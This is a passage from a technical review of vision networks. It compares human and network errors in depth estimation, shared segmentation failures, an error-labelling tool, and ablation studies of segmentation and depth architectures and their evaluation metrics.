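Shared errors are weaker evidence about how networks work than different errors are, because networks that work differently can still make the same errors. The chance correction in κ also treats all images as equally hard. If ten images are too blurred for anyone to recognise, two unrelated classifiers may fail on exactly those ten, which gives a κ of 1.

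Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten classifiers, ranging from a random forest to a transformer, to label the pixels of a farmland image that records 204 wavelengths. In all five training runs, all ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels. In the run the researchers examined, 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that all ten missed came from confusing one particular class with another. They attribute this confusion to the two classes' similar spectra, so the shared errors seem to come from the data rather than from a shared strategy.

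### Depth errors in people and networks

Depth predictions can be wrong by different amounts, so comparing them requires a different measure. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) asked people to estimate distances in metres at 16 points in each of 652 outdoor KITTI photographs and 654 indoor NYU-v2 photographs. About 3,000 participants remained after screening, and each photograph received an average of about 18 valid responses. The researchers compared these estimates with the predictions of 69 depth networks at the same points.

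Human and network estimates would correlate strongly even if their errors had nothing in common, because both follow the true depth. Partial correlation removes the part of each that is a linear function of the true depth and correlates what remains:

$$r_{hm \mid t} = \frac{r_{hm} - r_{ht}\,r_{mt}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ht}^2)(1 - r_{mt}^2)}}$$

The letters *h*, *m* and *t* stand for the human estimates, the model's estimates and the true depth. If the human estimates correlate 0.90 with the true depth, the model's estimates correlate 0.95 with it, and the two sets of estimates correlate 0.88 with each other, the partial correlation is only 0.18. Kubota and Fukiage calculated the partial correlation separately for each photograph and then averaged the results.

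To measure agreement among people, they repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the halves' average estimates. After a standard correction for the smaller groups, the partial correlation was 0.940 for KITTI and 0.960 for NYU-v2. People's average errors are therefore highly consistent, but individuals agree less. *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025), an earlier study of the same indoor photographs, reports a partial correlation of 0.808 between half-groups but only 0.508 between individual observers. Even a network that made the same errors as one typical person would therefore fall short of the group figures.

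People tend to underestimate large distances and to judge points lower in the picture as closer than they are. The second bias resembles MonoDepth's reliance on height in the frame. However, most networks in the earlier study had only a slight bias of this kind, and some trained on KITTI had the opposite bias when tested indoors. The networks may still use height, because training on measured depth can teach a network to use the cue with little systematic error, and errors show that a network uses a cue only where the cue is misleading.

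The errors of most of the 69 networks correlated positively with human errors, but much less strongly than the errors of the two halves of the human group correlated with each other. The networks with the most human-like errors had middling accuracy. The most accurate networks made similar errors to one another despite differences in architecture and training, and those errors differed from human ones.

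The earlier study seems to conflict with this, because its more accurate networks were somewhat more human-like. The rank correlation between error and human similarity was −0.39 across 64 networks after rescaling. But both findings could hold if similarity rises from poor to middling accuracy and then levels off or falls, since a rank correlation can still show a weak overall rise in that case. The studies also used different numbers of points per photograph (8 and 16), and the earlier one pooled all photographs to calculate its main partial correlation.

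Kubota and Fukiage suggest that accurate networks converge because training strongly rewards small depth errors. Faulty measurements could also contribute. If a sensor places a point 10 centimetres too far away, every network that predicts the true distance will appear to place it 10 centimetres too close. The most accurate networks have few other errors, so these apparent errors would make them look alike. This explanation would also fit the weak relation between the two datasets, which come from different sensors, but Kubota and Fukiage do not test it.

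How closely a network's errors resembled people's on NYU-v2 only weakly predicted how closely they did on KITTI (correlation 0.28). No architecture or training method was consistently more human-like. Versions trained on NYU-v2 often were, even on KITTI, but there were several exceptions. A network that makes human-like errors on one kind of scene may therefore not do so in general.

The evaluation points were at least 5 pixels from the borders of image segments, so the comparison excludes errors at object boundaries. Similar errors could also come from different cues. Ruling that out would require changing the cues or the network, as in the tilt-illusion experiment with γ-Net.

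### Shared failures in medical segmentation

In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared segmentation errors between networks, without human participants. They froze 11 pretrained encoders and trained a 1 by 1 convolution on each encoder's features four times, with different random seeds. The networks outlined polyps, the heart's left ventricle, brain tumours, and the optic disc and cup in retinal photographs. For each pair of trained networks, they correlated the Dice scores across the test images.

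Networks with the same encoder, or with two closely related versions of DINOv2, had average correlations between 0.867 and 0.955, depending on the task. For other pairs, the averages ranged from 0.230 to 0.675. High correlations are unsurprising when networks share identical frozen features. The second range has more practical importance, because hospitals may combine several networks in the hope that they fail on different patients. Choi and colleagues express the benefit as an effective number of networks:

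$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

*M* is the actual number of networks, and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. A failure is a Dice score below a cut-off that marks off roughly the worst third of all scores. With four networks and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 4/2.5 = 1.6. For groups of four different encoders, the average effective number ranged from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc.

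Hard images could make all networks fail together, so the researchers estimated each image's difficulty from a separate set of encoders and removed its effect. Pairs of networks with the same or closely related encoders still had more similar scores than other pairs. A shared encoder therefore contributes to this similarity, but difficulty may still explain much of the correlation between networks with different encoders.

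Fine-tuning made the encoders' failures more alike for the optic cup. It raised the average correlation between different encoders from 0.310 to 0.657 and reduced the effective size of a group of four from 2.42 to 1.65. For polyps, the effective size hardly changed. The optic cup result resembles the convergence of accurate depth networks. Training on the same images may remove errors specific to each encoder and leave those caused by difficult images or doubtful labels.

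Shared training data can also produce shared errors across separately developed models. *In search of truth* (2025) compares six models that outline anatomy in medical scans. Only the four known to share training data made errors in the ribs and vertebrae. With six models, this match would occur by chance one time in 15, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Labelling the causes of depth failures

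Comparing errors shows whether two systems fail alike, but not why either fails. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built the Vision Error Observatory to label likely causes of depth-estimation failures and test those labels. They applied it to eight models but ran most of the detailed tests on the small version of Depth Anything V2.

The procedure first fits a scale and a shift for each image. A pixel fails if its predicted depth is still off by more than a factor of 1.25. A failure region is a group of at least 25 connected failing pixels. In the 654 NYU-v2 test photographs, 2.7% of the model's pixels failed on average, forming 6,325 failure regions.

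For each region, the program measures cues such as contrast, area and the share of pixels on a depth edge. It then scores four possible causes: an occluding boundary (where a nearer object hides a farther one), a thin object, a textureless surface, and a reflection. The score for cause *k* is

$$r_k = \frac{\sigma(w_k \cdot z_k + b_k)}{\tau_k}$$

where $z_k$ contains at most three cues, $w_k$ and $b_k$ are fitted weights, σ turns the sum into a probability, and $\tau_k$ is a threshold for that cause. The region gets the label with the highest score, or "ambiguous" if no score reaches 1. A fifth label, poor lighting, uses a hand-written rule.

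Because the thresholds differ (0.330 for boundaries and 0.143 for thin objects), the program can assign a region the less probable label. If a region has a probability of 0.40 for boundary and 0.20 for thin object, dividing each by its threshold gives scores of 1.21 and 1.40. The program then labels the region a thin object, even though its probability for boundary is twice as high.

Boundary was the most common label, with 3,015 regions, but these regions were small and contained only 8.6% of the pixels in failure regions. The 468 textureless regions contained 65.2%.

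### Agreement with annotations

The first test compared the labels with existing annotations of the images, such as object outlines and walls. AUROC (the same measure as AUC) is the probability that a region with the relevant annotation gets a higher score than one without it, so random scores would give 0.5. The last two columns show results for NYU-v2, where the researchers first tried the best single cue alone, then stopped counting a pixel as a failure if a prediction within 2 pixels of it matched the measured depth.

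| Label | AUROC, NYU-v2 | AUROC, Hypersim | AUROC, iBims-1 | Best single cue, AUROC | Failing pixels left with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 34% |
| Thin object | 0.73 | 0.81 | – | 0.66 | 29% |
| Reflection | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 94% |
| Textureless | 0.58 | 0.50 | – | 0.59 | 93% |

The boundary label did best overall, but some of its success on NYU-v2 and Hypersim, a synthetic dataset, arises because the same reference depth helps define both the annotated boundaries and the cues. On iBims-1, where people drew the edges by hand, AUROC was 0.69, and the size of the depth step alone gave 0.68. The label therefore indicates little more than that the failure is near a jump in depth.

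The 2-pixel tolerance removed about two thirds of the failing pixels in boundary regions but only 15% of those away from annotated boundaries. This suggests that most boundary failures are edges displaced by a pixel or two. The model may have misplaced these edges, or the photograph and the sensor reading may be slightly misaligned.

The reflection label depends mostly on missing sensor readings, which are common near mirrors and windows. Hypersim has no missing readings, and none of its 3,279 failure regions got the label. The annotations identified textureless surfaces only crudely, since they marked walls and ceilings whether or not they had texture.

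Ali and colleagues also withdrew a claim, made in an earlier, unpublished version of the project, that each architecture has its own mix of failures. The mix did not differ consistently between DPT-Hybrid, which has a convolutional front end, and DPT-Large, a purer transformer. Across the eight models, boundary failures made up a larger share of all failures in the models that had fewer failures. But on NYU-v2 and DIODE, another depth dataset, boundary failures stayed nearly constant as a share of all pixels, so the mix changed mainly because other failures became rarer.

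### Raters, edits and retraining

Five people, three of whom had co-written the study, then examined 300 regions without knowing the program's labels and chose a main cause for each. The program's labels matched the raters' consensus only about as often as expected by chance (κ = 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.110). On the regions it labelled, the program agreed with the consensus 25% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would have agreed 33% of the time.

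Consensus support clearly exceeded the base rate only for the textureless label, at 50% of the regions that had it compared with 23% of all regions. For boundaries, the figures were 28% and 21%, too close to distinguish reliably. The raters thus favoured different labels from those in the annotations.

The third test involved editing the photographs, where each edit should help regions with the relevant label more than control regions of similar size, depth and initial error. Enlarging the input by a factor of 1.5 reduced the relative error by 0.015 in boundary regions and 0.006 in the controls. Enlarging the input for thin objects and brightening it for poor lighting did not reliably help the labelled regions more than the controls. Adding texture helped the controls more than the textureless regions, though this difference was not reliable either.

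The one successful edit modestly supports the boundary label. Ali and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they had changed the controls after an earlier null result. A larger input could also help by letting the model place edges more precisely, whether or not occlusion makes depth hard to judge.

For the last test, they fine-tuned the model's decoder with extra weight on the diagnosed regions, so that these regions made up 20% of the training loss. As a control, they moved the same region shapes to other images. The table gives the relative error on annotated test pixels. In the two middle rows, they weighted boundary regions for the first column and textureless regions for the second.

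| Training | Boundary pixels | Wall and ceiling pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1136 | 0.0474 |
| Fine-tuning without extra weights | 0.0926 | 0.0437 |
| Extra weight on shapes moved to other images | 0.0932 | 0.0441 |
| Extra weight on diagnosed regions | 0.1131 | 0.0480 |
| Extra weight on all failure regions | 0.0950 | 0.0466 |

Weighting the diagnosed regions raised the error in those regions compared with both ordinary fine-tuning and the control. For boundaries, the weighting cancelled nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. Smaller weights did less harm but still gave higher boundary error than the controls.

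The weighting did reduce error in the targeted boundary regions of the training photographs, to 0.173 in one run, compared with 0.312 after ordinary fine-tuning. The model seems to have learned those regions without learning to handle boundaries in general. If many reference edges are off by a pixel or two, a heavy weight also trains the model to reproduce those measurement errors.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with Segment Anything. Fine-tuning it on the branching objects it segmented poorly gave slightly worse results on new images than fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones. Both experiments left the encoder frozen, so the failure of these remedies is weak evidence against the explanations they were based on.

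### Wrong labels, disagreeing raters or mixed causes

Some labels are probably wrong, most clearly the reflection label. When Ali and colleagues removed specular (mirror-like) and other non-diffuse light from Hypersim images, depth error fell more in regions that had contained more of it (rank correlation −0.26). Reflected light therefore seems to cause depth errors, but the program's reflection label covered none of those regions.

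The raters were not a reliable standard either. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.32, and the two outside raters spent about four seconds on each region. But the raters' inconsistency doesn't fully explain why the program matched them poorly. Alpha was 0.48 among the three most consistent raters, yet the program agreed with their consensus no better (κ = 0.04). Ali and colleagues chose this group after seeing the first results, so the comparison is only a rough check.

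A single error may also have several causes. A shiny chair leg, for example, is thin, reflects light and has an occluding boundary on each side. The raters disagreed most about thin objects and boundaries, probably because most failure regions are narrow bands along edges. If several properties together cause an error, two careful raters can choose different main causes and both be partly right. Methods that look only for easily described errors may miss such combinations. For example, *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) restricts its search to recurring errors that people can interpret.

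With rendered scenes, researchers don't have to choose a single label. As with the removal of reflected light, they could change the thickness of the chair leg, its surface or the lighting while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. Changing these properties separately and together would show how much each contributes to the error and whether their effects combine.

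## Where the gains in accuracy came from

Scores for segmentation, depth and edge detection have risen over the past decade. The table shows one benchmark for each task. The segmentation scores for 2022 to 2025 come from *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025), the depth scores for those years from *Is Pre-training Applicable to the Decoder for Dense Prediction?* (Ning, Gan and colleagues, 2025), and all the edge scores from Çetinkaya and colleagues. The oldest segmentation and depth scores come from Losch and colleagues and You and colleagues, respectively, who tested earlier networks. Two of the 2026 scores are for Vision Banana, an image generator that *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) adapted to vision tasks.

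| Period | Cityscapes, mean IoU | NYU-v2, delta-1 share | BSDS500, ODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 77.6 (PSPNet, 2017) | 0.874 (SENet-154 network, 2019) | 0.788 (HED, 2015) |
| 2022 | 83.3 (Mask2Former) | 0.922 (NeW CRFs) | 0.824 (EDTER) |
| 2024 | 84.8 (Mask2Former, Depth Anything encoder) | 0.989 (Metric3D v2) | 0.834 (DiffusionEdge) |
| 2025 | 84.2 (EoMT) | 0.990 (×Net) | 0.847 (SAUGE) |
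| 2026 | 69.9 (Vision Banana, no Cityscapes training) | 0.948 (Vision Banana, no NYU-v2 training) | 0.854 (SAUGE with MatchED) |

The most striking improvement is in depth estimation. In 2019, the predicted depth was off by more than a factor of 1.25 for 12.6% of NYU-v2 pixels, and by 2025 this had fallen to 1.0%. Cityscapes scores have risen little since 2022. The lower 2026 scores don't show a decline, because they come from Vision Banana, which was not trained on either dataset.

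A new network usually differs from earlier ones in several ways at once, including architecture, starting weights, training data and training procedure. The comparison by Ning and colleagues gives a first hint about which of these matter. Six depth methods with the same encoder, Swin-L, scored between 0.921 and 0.936 on NYU-v2, despite their different decoders and loss functions. Depth Anything scored 0.984 with DPT, an architecture from 2021. Liu and colleagues attribute its success to its starting weights, which came from DINOv2, and to its training set of 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images. But these changes were made together, so the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

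### Medical scans under equal conditions

*nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared architectures for segmenting 3D medical scans. The baseline was nnU-Net, a 2018 framework that automatically configures a U-Net for each new dataset. Many later papers reported that a new network beat U-Net, but the new network often had an advantage, such as extra data, pretraining or more compute.

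The researchers trained 19 network variants on six datasets, each on a single graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. All but one started from random weights. They divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The table gives Dice scores in percent for KiTS (kidney tumours) and AMOS (abdominal organs), two of the datasets they consider most informative.

| Network | Type | KiTS | AMOS | Training, hours |
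|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | Convolutional | 86.04 | 88.64 | 9 |
| nnU-Net, residual encoder, medium | Convolutional | 86.79 | 88.77 | 12 |
| nnU-Net, residual encoder, extra large | Convolutional | 88.67 | 89.68 | 66 |
| MedNeXt | Convolutional | 88.25 | 89.62 | 68 |
| CoTr | Transformer and convolutions | 84.59 | 88.02 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR, version 2 | Transformer | 84.14 | 86.24 | 15 |
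| nnFormer | Transformer | 75.85 | 81.55 | 8 |
| U-Mamba | Mamba layers in the bottleneck | 86.22 | 89.13 | 24 |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | Convolutional | 85.98 | 89.04 | 24 |

The last two rows are the cleanest test of Mamba layers, which process the image as a sequence and carry a summary forward from step to step. U-Mamba's original comparison paired these layers with a residual encoder, which the baseline lacked. Isensee and colleagues kept that encoder and switched off only the Mamba layers. Averaged over all six datasets, Dice was 87.05 with the layers and 87.07 without them.

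The transformers did worse than the original nnU-Net on both datasets in the table. But on ACDC, a set of heart scans, nnFormer (92.40) and SwinUNETR version 2 (92.01) beat nnU-Net (91.54), so the paper's general statement that transformers fail to match it is slightly too strong. Making the residual network larger added almost 2 points on KiTS, so a large new network should be compared with a baseline of similar size.

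Configuration could matter even more. The original SwinUNETR scored 81.27 on KiTS inside nnU-Net and 52.82 inside Auto3DSeg, a rival framework, even though the Auto3DSeg version started from pretrained weights. On AMOS, however, the Auto3DSeg version scored slightly higher.

Some of the earlier claims of a better architecture may have been based on noise. In several papers that made such claims, half or more of the evidence came from BTCV, which has only 30 scans. A single method's score varied more between the five parts of that dataset than average scores varied between methods.

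The group that built nnU-Net also produced the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the best of the three networks in Auto3DSeg was also convolutional. The results apply to training from scratch on at most 1,251 scans, and Isensee and colleagues expect that transformers may do better with more data and better pretraining.

### Segmentation with almost no decoder

Kerssies and colleagues used a large transformer pretrained on photographs to test how much the rest of a segmentation network contributes. They started with a network that combines the transformer, DINOv2, with three other parts. An adapter, a small convolutional network, adds feature maps at several resolutions. A pixel decoder merges these maps, and a transformer decoder turns them into masks.

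The researchers removed one component after another and trained each version of the network. They measured panoptic quality (PQ) on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. PQ is highest when a network finds every object as a separate segment, names it correctly and outlines it exactly.

| Network | PQ | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.1 | 29 |
| Without the adapter | 56.7 | 36 |
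| Also without the pixel decoder | 56.9 | 61 |
| Also without multiple resolutions | 56.7 | 64 |
| Also without the transformer decoder | 56.2 | 61 |
| Also without masked attention in use (EoMT) | 56.0 | 128 |

The final network, the Encoder-only Mask Transformer (EoMT), works as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and all but the last four transformer layers process them as usual.
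2. A set of learned lists of numbers, called queries, joins the patches. In the last four layers, attention passes information between queries and patches.
3. Each query produces class scores and a list $\hat q$ that represents one segment. The score for including position *p* in that segment is $\hat q \cdot F(p)$, where $F(p)$ contains the image features at *p*.

A few small layers first enlarge the grid of features to a quarter of the image's resolution. These layers are a decoder in the usual sense, so the term "encoder-only" is not quite accurate, but they are far simpler than the components they replace.

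Whether the other components matter depends on the size of the transformer and its pretraining:

| Transformer and pretraining | Complete network, PQ | EoMT, PQ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant, DINOv2 | 57.7 | 57.0 | 0.7 |
| Large, DINOv2 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 1.1 |
| Large, ImageNet-21k classification | 53.9 | 50.0 | 3.9 |
| Large, ImageNet-1k classification | 50.4 | 44.3 | 6.1 |
| Small, DINOv2 | 50.5 | 44.7 | 5.8 |

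The extra components seem to provide something that a small or weakly pretrained transformer lacks and a large, well-pretrained one has already learned. Kerssies and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns fine detail because part of its training is filling in hidden patches. This is plausible, but the pretraining methods they compare also use different data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of filling in patches.

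The training procedure had a larger effect than the removed modules. Early in training, EoMT restricts each query's attention to the region it currently predicts for its segment, then gradually lifts this restriction. A network trained without the restriction scored 53.2, compared with 56.0, though it also lacked the extra supervision that comes with predicting those regions. The two finished networks have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference in scores.

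### Pretrained weights in the decoder

In most dense-prediction networks, the encoder starts from pretrained weights and the decoder from random ones. An ordinary decoder can't load a classifier's weights because a classifier shrinks its feature maps and a decoder enlarges them. Ning and colleagues designed ×Net to avoid this problem. It first enlarges the encoder's output, then multiplies it by features of the original image and sends the result through a second pretrained classifier. A final module combines the outputs of that classifier's four stages.

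They used the same pretrained encoder throughout and tested a variant called ×Net-I, which multiplies the encoded features directly with the photograph:

| Decoder | Decoder's starting weights | NYU-v2, delta-1 share | ADE20K, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Random | 0.889 | 42.82 |
| ×Net-I | Random | 0.899 | 42.67 |
| ×Net-I | ImageNet-1k | 0.908 | 44.83 |
| ×Net-I | ImageNet-22k | 0.912 | 45.80 |

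The new architecture alone did not improve segmentation accuracy. Adding pretrained weights raised it by about 3 points. For depth, the architecture and the weights each added about 1 percentage point.

Ning and colleagues argue that pretraining gives the decoder knowledge of objects. In their pictures of the mixed features, a pretrained decoder separates a sofa from its surroundings more clearly than a randomly initialised one. But this decoder also receives the photograph, so it could equally be called a second encoder. The gain may come from processing the image with two pretrained networks rather than from better decoding.

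Removing the encoder-to-decoder connections at intermediate resolutions raised mean IoU from 44.82 to 45.34, unlike in many other skip-connection ablations. Ning and colleagues had expected these connections to interfere with pretrained layers, because they add inputs that the layers did not receive during pretraining.

### Data and starting weights in Depth Anything 3

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, built a model that estimates depth and camera position from one or more photographs. Its encoder is an ordinary DINOv2 transformer. They compared it with a design of similar size that stacks two transformers, modelled on an earlier network called VGGT. On ScanNet++, a set of indoor scenes, the F-score for the reconstructed 3D surfaces was 51.1 for the single transformer and 12.2 for the stacked design. (The paper's text puts the stacked design at 79.8% of the baseline's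 performance, which doesn't match its own table.)

The simpler design, a single transformer, did better, but Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining. The single transformer had pretrained weights throughout, while two thirds of the layers in the stacked design had none. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the two designs would perform with equal pretraining.

Depth Anything 3 also keeps a DPT-style decoder, which has shared early layers and separate final layers for depth and for the camera rays. Replacing it with two independent decoders lowered the F-score to 46.6 on ScanNet++ and from 47.0 to 11.5 on HiRoom, a set of rendered rooms, but raised it slightly on a third dataset. Decoder design can evidently still matter a lot in some tasks.

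The causes are easiest to separate in the single-image "teacher" model that produces training labels for the others. Lin and colleagues found that a larger collection of rendered training images raised its average delta-1 share over five datasets from 0.919 to 0.929, and that training at several resolutions raised it further, to 0.938. Their new loss function made almost no difference (0.919 against 0.918 for a simpler loss). Changing the form of the output, for example from depth to inverse depth, changed the score by less than 0.01.

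### An image generator that estimates depth

Vision Banana departs further from the usual design. Gabeur and colleagues built it by continuing to train Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its original data mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks. The model outputs an image for every task. For segmentation, the prompt assigns a colour to each class, and a program converts the colours in the image back into labels.

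Depth needs a colour code that can represent any distance. The researchers first convert a distance *d* in metres into a number between 0 and 1. With their settings, the formula is

$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}$$

Each value of *f* corresponds to one colour on a path from black to white along the edges of the colour cube. A car at 10 metres has an *f* of 0.75, and one at 20 metres has an *f* of 0.89. The first 4.1 metres take up half the path, so nearby distances get the finest resolution. To read a depth map, a program finds the colour on the path closest to each pixel's colour, then reverses the formula to get the distance.

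| Delta-1 share | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYU-v2 (indoor) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE (indoor part) | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Vision Banana's depth training data all came from rendered scenes, and it has a higher average than Depth Anything 3 without using the camera's focal length, which Depth Anything 3 needs. But without the DIODE dataset, Depth Anything 3 would be ahead, 0.944 to 0.933. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, Vision Banana scored only 0.643, compared with 0.840 for UniK3D, a specialist network.

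Vision Banana beat SAM 3 at segmentation on Cityscapes (69.9 against 65.2) when neither had trained on that dataset. A specialist model trained on Cityscapes scored 84.2. Vision Banana costs far more to run than specialist models.

Gabeur and colleagues show that an image generator can become a strong depth estimator with little extra training. They conclude that learning to generate images teaches a model to understand them, but they didn't train a comparable model without image generation. The size of Nano Banana Pro or the breadth of its data could explain much of its performance. They kept the benchmarks' training data out of the added vision tasks, but similar images could still have been in the generator's original training data.

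### What remains of the encoder-decoder explanation

EoMT has no skip connections and hardly any decoder, yet it is nearly as accurate as the complete network. So the "what" and "where" account of encoders and skip connections can't explain in general why these networks are accurate, though it may still describe a particular U-Net correctly.

Part of the explanation is that a plain transformer has no pooling, so it doesn't lose the location information that skip connections restore. In EoMT, every patch keeps its place in the grid from the first layer to the last. The only spatial detail that a patch's list of numbers has to preserve is the detail inside that 16-pixel patch.

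This also makes the network harder to study one part at a time. In Mask2Former, a researcher can examine the image features separately from the decoder that groups them into segments, but EoMT's last four layers compute the features and group them together. For Vision Banana, researchers would have to work out how an image generator represents distance before drawing it as a colour, and Nano Banana Pro is a closed commercial model.

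The older explanation is still relevant where the older networks are still useful. Convolutional U-Nets were still the best choice in the benchmark by Isensee and colleagues, and small transformers lost 4 to 6 points of panoptic quality (PQ) without the extra components.

### Depth scores and bumpy surfaces

All these comparisons rely on the assumption that a higher score means a better prediction. In *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for depth. They took correct depth maps of 95 computer-generated scenes and damaged them in controlled ways, such as blurring object boundaries, stretching the depth range or making smooth surfaces bumpy. They then measured how quickly each score got worse as the damage increased.

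Small bumps in a predicted surface can barely affect depth accuracy but make the surface's angles badly wrong. Suppose a network predicts a flat wall 4 metres away as a rippled surface, with ripples 2 centimetres high on either side of the true depth and 10 centimetres apart. The relative error never exceeds 0.5%, and every pixel counts as correct for the delta-1 share. But the slope of the ripples reaches 2π × 2/10, or about 1.26, so parts of the predicted wall tilt by more than 50 degrees.

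For comparison, Wu and colleagues asked people whether a given depth map was the correct one for an image. They expressed the sensitivity of score *A* to damage of type *P* relative to human judgement *H* as

$$R(A; H \mid P) = \frac{A'(0)}{H'(0)}$$

where the derivatives are the rates at which the score and the human judgement change when the damage is still very small. They rescaled the results so that people have a sensitivity of 1 to every kind of damage.

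| Score | Fine bumps | Broad bumps | Blurred boundaries | Stretched depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute relative error | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.87 |
| Delta-1 share | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.66 |
| Boundary F-score | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| RelNormal (new) | 1.70 | 1.28 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| People | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No existing score in the study had a sensitivity above 0.20 to either kind of bump. The researchers designed RelNormal to fill this gap. It compares the angles between nearby surface patches in the predicted and true scenes.

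The choice of score can change which network looks better. On average over nine standard datasets, Metric3D v2 beat Depth Pro on a strict version of the delta-1 share, 0.43 to 0.38, after the best scale and shift were applied. Depth Pro clearly won on RelNormal, 0.36 to 0.45, where lower is better. Noise in the measured depths can affect RelNormal, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The human results depend partly on how people viewed the depth maps. Wu and colleagues removed the surface texture and lit the shapes from several directions, which makes bumps easy to see. People looking at an ordinary coloured depth map would probably miss many of them. The researchers also don't present human judgement as the right standard for every use. Ripples may be a problem for a robot that has to place a cup on a table, but not for one that only has to stop before a wall.

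Depth Anything 3 shows that depth maps can look better while scoring worse. Training its metric version with labels from the teacher model made the maps visibly sharper, but the delta-1 share fell from 0.965 to 0.947 on KITTI and from 0.969 to 0.966 on NYU-v2. Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict whether a network makes human-like errors.

### Whether testing is enough

The controlled comparisons show which ingredients raise accuracy, but not how a network uses them to compute an answer. That gap arguably doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the network. Kerssies and colleagues trained networks on Cityscapes and tested them on BRAVO, a benchmark of unfamiliar conditions. Mask2Former scored 69.4 with a Swin-L encoder and 78.0 with a DINOv2 encoder. A user can choose the second network from these scores alone, without a theory of what DINOv2 has learned.

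Attempts to explain networks also have a mixed record. The Vision Error Observatory, for example, had poor results. If a network will only process images from one fixed factory camera, a large test set from that camera is a better reason to trust it than an uncertain explanation of its features.

The case against relying on tests is strongest when the conditions of use are open-ended. The same two Mask2Former networks differed by only 1.2 points on Cityscapes, which did not predict their 8.6-point gap on BRAVO. Somebody had to build a suitable benchmark to reveal that gap. MonoDepth's reliance on shadows is harder to detect with benchmarks, since ordinary KITTI scores would not reveal it.

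Van Dijk and de Croon found MonoDepth's reliance on the shadow by editing images, without tracing any computation inside the network. Knowing a network's cues can therefore be enough to foresee failures, even without knowing its internal mechanism. But such knowledge may not transfer to the next network. DPT, for example, did not need the shadow, so researchers have to repeat the experiments for each new model.
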